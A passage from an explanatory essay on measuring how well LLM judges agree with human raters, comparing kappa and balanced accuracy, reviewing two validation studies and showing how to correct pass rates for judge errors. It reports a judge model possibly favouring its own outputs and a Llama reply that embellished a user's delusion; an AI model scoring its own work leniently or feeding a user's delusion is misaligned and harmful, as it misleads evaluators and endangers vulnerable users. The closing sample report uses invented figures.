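The judge in *Beyond Social Pressure* has the lowest of the three Landis and Koch labels, but it is the only one that agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers conclude that unclear cases caused most of the disagreement. This is plausible, but the comparison used 30 items, so the kappa between people could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

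A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other isn't good enough if people barely agree. The seven readers of short stories had an average alpha of 0.07, and a judge that matched them at that level would be of little use for scoring single stories. When agreement is this low, the researcher should first find out whether clearer anchors help the readers agree more.

### The case for balanced accuracy

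Some researchers would replace kappa altogether. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from a common use of judges, which is to compare how often different models pass or fail. Suppose a judge passes a share TPR of the texts that deserve to pass and a share FPR of those that don't. If the true pass rate is x, the judge will report

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

A true difference of Δx between two models therefore appears as (TPR − FPR) × Δx. The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracies on the two labels, equals (J + 1)/2. In the first workshop example, where kappa was 0.50, the judge passed 88.6% of the passages that the human accepted and 40% of those that the human rejected. Balanced accuracy is 0.74 and J is about 0.49, so a true difference of 20 points between two candidates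 would appear as about 10.

J and balanced accuracy don't depend on how common each label is, which is their main advantage. The judge that correctly labels 90% of good passages and 90% of bad ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in every row of the table of Landis and Koch's labels. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety rule. The kappas in the table below follow from their counts.

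| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher on raw agreement and kappa, while judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because it preserves more of any true difference between models. But A's extra false alarms make its reported rates vary more from sample to sample. For two models with violation rates near 8%, the reported difference relative to its sampling error is only about 1% larger for A than for B. The two judges would be almost equally good at telling such models apart, so the choice should depend on whether a missed violation is worse than a false alarm.

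In 100,000 simulated scenarios, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This is good evidence against raw accuracy and F1, but the simulation didn't include kappa. The researchers also drew the judges' error rates completely at random, so many of them were worse than guessing.

The study objects to kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, not accuracy against the truth. That may be fair for safety rules or software tests. For tone, the "truth" is usually one or two people's opinion, and mistakes in those labels distort balanced accuracy as well. Suppose 5% of passages have the wrong tone, and a human reader mislabels 5% of the good passages and 5% of the bad ones. Half of the passages the reader rejects are then fine. Scored against these labels, a judge that made no mistakes would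 seem to miss half of the bad passages, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.75 and a kappa of about 0.63. Having several people read each passage would improve both figures without any change to the judge.

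## Two published validation reports compared

Two studies report similar kappas for their judge models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) reports 0.79 between a judge and a human reader. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.75 for its best judge. But the 0.79 comes from 50 responses that the judge model itself wrote, while the 0.75 comes from 448 verdicts on text by other models. Neither study publishes the judge's two error rates, which a researcher needs to correct the final scores.

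### Causal caution, scored by a tested model

Okumura tested whether models warn that a correlation may not be causal. In one of six scenarios, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. Each scenario had two prompts, one asking for an academic analysis of causal relationships and the other for management advice. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every prompt ten times, which gave 480 responses.

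Claude Opus 4.7 then scored all 480 responses from 0 to 3. A response gets a 0 if it treats the correlation as causal, a 1 if it adds only a vague reservation, a 2 if it names a specific alternative explanation, and a 3 if it explains the limits of the evidence, for example by pointing out the need for a control group. A strength of these anchors is that they describe things a judge can find in the text. If a 2 or 3 counts as cautious, the models were cautious in 92% to 100% of academic responses but only 7% to 18% of practical ones.

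For the human check, Okumura alone scored 50 responses without seeing the judge's scores. Okumura and the judge gave the same score to 45 responses and were one point apart on the other five, for a kappa of 0.786. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.96. All 50 came from the main experiment's 60 practical responses by Claude Opus 4.7, so the check covered none of the other 420 responses.

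To its credit, the paper discloses that the judge was also a candidate, that this could bias the scores, and that the only human rater had designed the rubric. Five one-point disagreements in 50 can move the judge's average by at most 0.1 points, so Opus can't have overrated its own practical responses by much, at least by the author's standard.

The Opus judge may still have underrated the other models. Its average scores for practical responses were 1.12 for itself, 1.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.78 for GPT-5.5 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That order could reflect real differences or a bias towards Claude models, and only human scores for the GPT and Gemini responses could show which. Okumura takes the similar results for Opus and Sonnet as a sign that the bias wasn't extreme, but a judge biased towards Claude models would favour both.

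Self-preference can't explain the drop in caution, because the drop appeared in all four models. General inaccuracy is also unlikely to explain it. A judge's overall pass rate lies between its pass rates for bad and good texts. Opus passed every academic response from three of the models, but only 1 of 200 practical responses in five of the scenarios. If its error rates were the same for both kinds of prompt, they must have been close to zero. Opus could have made many errors only if it judged academic and practical responses differently, and a check limited to practical responses can't show whether it did.

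The prompts are a bigger problem. The methods section describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical, but an appendix explains that the practical prompts don't repeat the figures. One contains only a statement that a company would like to adopt AI agents and a question about where to start. Five of the six practical prompts contain no data, and each ran in a new session, so the models had no correlation to be cautious about. The sixth, the consulting scenario, does include data, and the models were cautious in 34 of its 40 practical responses.

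Okumura attributes this exception to the wording of the question, which asked how to judge the matter instead of how to proceed. The missing data would explain it equally well. Kappa could not have revealed the problem, because a judge and a human can agree perfectly that a response mentions no confounder.

### Replies to users with signs of psychosis

Reese and colleagues tested whether judge models can check the safety of replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. They took 16 cases from the clinical literature and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite them as messages from the patient. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 each answered all 16 messages, giving 64 replies.

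The researchers wrote seven yes/no criteria with advice from three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists. The criteria include whether a reply validates, embellishes or challenges a delusion, and whether it fails to recommend professional help. Llama embellished one delusion by telling a user who claimed to have magical powers that they should put up a "protective barrier" against the forces pursuing them.

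Two people independently applied every criterion to every reply, making 448 judgements each. The kappa between them was 0.80. They then discussed each disagreement and agreed on a label. Neither had clinical training, although clinicians had given them guidance. The labels therefore show how careful laypeople apply criteria that clinicians helped to write, and specialists might have judged some cases differently.

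The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. To avoid self-preference, the researchers chose models that hadn't written any of the replies, and no judge came from the same developer as a candidate. Each judge assessed one criterion at a time at temperature 0. The researchers repeated this with 25 random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices) and averaged the kappas.

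Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A jury that took the majority vote of the three reached 0.74. Reese and colleagues conclude that the best judge slightly outperformed the jury, but a difference of 0.01 is far too small to matter with 448 labels. They also needed the human labels to find out that Gemini was the best. Picking a judge at random would have given 0.66 on average, so the jury was a good choice for anyone who didn't know which judge to trust.

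The results by criterion varied much more. Individual judges' scores ranged from 0.34, for Kimi on its worst criterion, to 1.00, for Gemini on whether the reply failed to recommend professional help. The jury scored 0.97 on that criterion but only 0.34 on embellishment. A recommendation to see a doctor is easy to find, but to recognise embellishment a judge has to compare the reply with the user's story and decide whether it adds anything. Judging whether a passage about grief is written to elicit pity is probably more like recognising embellishment.

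A kappa pooled over several criteria can also be misleadingly high. Suppose a judge and a human both say yes to 90% of replies on one criterion and 10% on another, but each picks those replies at random. They agree on 82% of replies for each criterion, as chance predicts, so both kappas are 0. When the two criteria are pooled, each rater says yes half the time, chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa is 0.64. The judge would seem to agree well with the human only because both say yes far more often on the first criterion than on the second.

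### What the two reports leave out

| | Okumura | Reese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 32B, Kimi K2, and a jury of all three |
| Relation to the candidates | Was one of them, and another was from its family | None from the same developer |
| Rubric | One 0–3 scale | Seven yes/no criteria |
| Runs per response | One | 25 seeds, with only averages reported |
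| Human raters | The author | Two laypeople, who then agreed on a consensus |
| Human check | 50 of 480 responses, all by the judge model | All 64 replies, 448 labels |
| Kappa with human labels | 0.786 | 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56; jury 0.74 |
| Results by criterion | Only one criterion | 0.34 to 1.00 |
| Error rates, overall or by candidate | No | No |

Opus scored each response only once, so nobody can tell how many of its scores would change on a second run. A change from 1 to 2 would matter most, because it turns a response from incautious to cautious. The ten trials don't help, because they repeated the answers and not the scoring. Similarly, the average over 25 seeds doesn't show whether the verdicts were almost identical every time or kappa varied a lot from seed to seed.

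The study that reported the 0.786 had only one human rater, so it has no kappa between people for comparison. The psychosis study reports a kappa of 0.80 between two people, but its judges' kappas measure agreement with a consensus. A consensus is easier to match than one person, so Gemini's 0.75 doesn't show that it was almost as good as a human rater.

Reese and colleagues refined their judge prompts before the final runs but don't say which replies they used. If they used the 64 test replies, the kappas are probably somewhat too high. They published their code and data, so readers can calculate some of the missing figures, while Okumura offers the logs on request.

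The most important omission is the direction of the errors, which kappa doesn't show. A judge that misses a response validating a delusion does more harm than one that raises a false alarm. The causal-caution check could hardly have measured both kinds of error, because at the judge's pass rate only about nine of the 50 responses would have counted as cautious, nearly all from the consulting scenario.

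Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) give a fuller report in *L2-Bench*, a test of how well models plan language lessons. They compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the majority of human raters on 326 pass/fail verdicts and reported a kappa of 0.746, accuracy of 92.3%, an F1 of 0.932 and recall (also called sensitivity) of 0.948. They also repeated the comparison with stricter and looser definitions of a human majority, and they warn against comparing the judge's kappa with the agreement between individual raters.

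If the four reported measures all describe the same verdicts, they are slightly inconsistent, because the accuracy, F1 and recall imply a kappa of about 0.84 rather than the reported value. A table of the four counts (both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement) would have resolved this.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes usually reports the wrong pass rate, but a researcher who knows its error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests:

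true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of good texts that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it rejects, based on human labels of good and bad. If sensitivity is 0.90, specificity is 0.80 and the judge passes 60% of a model's texts, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.70, or about 57%. The denominator is Youden's J. The raw rate is too high because the judge wrongly passes about 9% of all texts and wrongly rejects only about 6%. For a very good model, the raw rate is too low. If 90% of a model's texts deserved to pass, the same judge would pass 83%.

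The correction adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If p is the observed rate over n texts, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ good texts, and q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones, the variance of θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Judging more texts shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues use this to build a confidence interval, with small adjustments for limited samples. In simulations with 200 human labels, their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw rate almost never did.

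In the example above, labels for 100 good and 100 bad texts give an estimate of 57% plus or minus 7 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of texts. Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but in their example the judge's pass rate equals its rate of wrong passes, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. The example above would need about 370 labels for an interval that narrow.

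If people labelled 200 random texts and the researcher ignored the judge, the estimate would still be 57% plus or minus 7 points, so the judge adds no precision here. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human labels alone. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

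A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same labels by starting from the human result and letting the judge adjust it:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all texts − judge's pass rate in the sample).

If the judge passes more of the full set than of the sample, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people. In the example, PPI++ would reduce the margin from 7 points to 5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that its intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, but they were still 27 to 30 points wide with few labels.

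PPI++ needs a random sample of the candidate's own texts. The 1978 formula also works with a validation set that contains more bad texts than a random sample would, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in that set as on the candidate's texts. Lee and colleagues extend the formula to scales with more levels, which requires more labels. For scores from 0 to 3, the researcher must estimate how often the judge gives each of the four scores to texts with each true score.

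Correction can also make a ranking worse. When Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by GPT-4.1's raw verdicts, the order matched the human ranking in 86% of trials. After correction with 10% of the human labels, it matched in only 46%. With 40% of the labels, correction raised the match rate from 61% to 75%. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never produced the human ranking, but its corrected verdicts did in 37% of trials. Correction is therefore most useful when the judge is clearly biased or labels are plentiful.

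### When error rates differ between candidates

The formula gives wrong answers if the judge is more lenient toward one candidate and the researcher uses the same error rates for both. Suppose two models each truly pass 57% of the time, and one of them is also the judge. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 on the other model's text and 0.65 on its own.

| | Other model's text | Judge's own text | Both together |
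|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| Kappa with human labels | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 57% | 57% | |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 52% | 62% | |

The judge gives its own model a false lead of six points. The pooled kappa of 0.64 doesn't show this, because it would be the same if specificity were 0.725 for both models. Correcting with the pooled error rates increases the false lead to ten points, because the correction divides it by a J of 0.625.

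Scoring more texts wouldn't help either. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out that this makes the estimated difference between two versions of a product more precise but leaves it biased. If the judge is more accurate on one version than on the other, the worse version can even score higher.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in exam answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one biology comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. On mathematics, the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but in Mistral Large's raw verdicts the gap was 4.6 points, with the less accurate model ahead. Mistral developed neither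 model, so a judge can have unequal error rates without favouring its own text.

The *L2-Bench* ranking could have the same problem. Its Claude judge put Claude Opus 4.7 first with 85.5%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 84.1%. If about 15% of criteria fail, wrongly passing an extra tenth of Claude's failures would produce that gap. Edgell and colleagues disclose that the judge and the top-ranked model belong to the same family, and warn that their narrow confidence intervals leave out the judge's errors. They also argue that separate pass/fail criteria leave less room for favouritism, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out an effect this small.

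Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate, along with the difference between them and its confidence interval. This takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.65, a researcher would need about 135 bad texts from each model, which means more than 300 texts per model if 43% are bad. The psychosis study had 16 replies per candidate, so readers would have learned very little from separate error rates for each criterion.

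### A model report for emotional tone

A report on the workshop passages and others like them could be as short as the following one. All the figures are invented.

Candidates A and B each wrote one passage for each of 400 briefs. The judge, model C (exact version and dates of use), belongs to neither candidate's family and did not see which candidate had written a passage. For each passage it answered the question "Would most readers come away with the feeling named in the brief, with no sentence working against it?" three times at a temperature of 1, explaining its reasoning before each verdict, and the majority verdict counts. The three verdicts matched for 84% of passages. Six of the 2,400 outputs were unreadable, and the judge repeated those. Three readers who had not helped to write the rubric labelled 200 random passages from each candidate without seeing the judge's verdicts or the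 candidates' names. The average kappa between two readers was 0.58. Kappa between the judge and the readers' majority ranged from 0.41 for ironic passages to 0.78 for joyful ones. The full prompt and all labels accompany this report.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers yes: judge yes / judge no | 108 / 12 | 99 / 11 |
| Readers no: judge yes / judge no | 16 / 64 | 27 / 63 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
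| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Judge's pass rate, all 400 passages | 61% | 65% |
| Corrected pass rate (PPI++) | 59% | 56% |
| 95% confidence interval | 53% to 65% | 50% to 62% |

The judge's raw pass rate is four points higher for B than for A, mostly because the judge passed more of B's bad passages. After correction, A leads by three points, but the intervals overlap too much for the report to name a winner.
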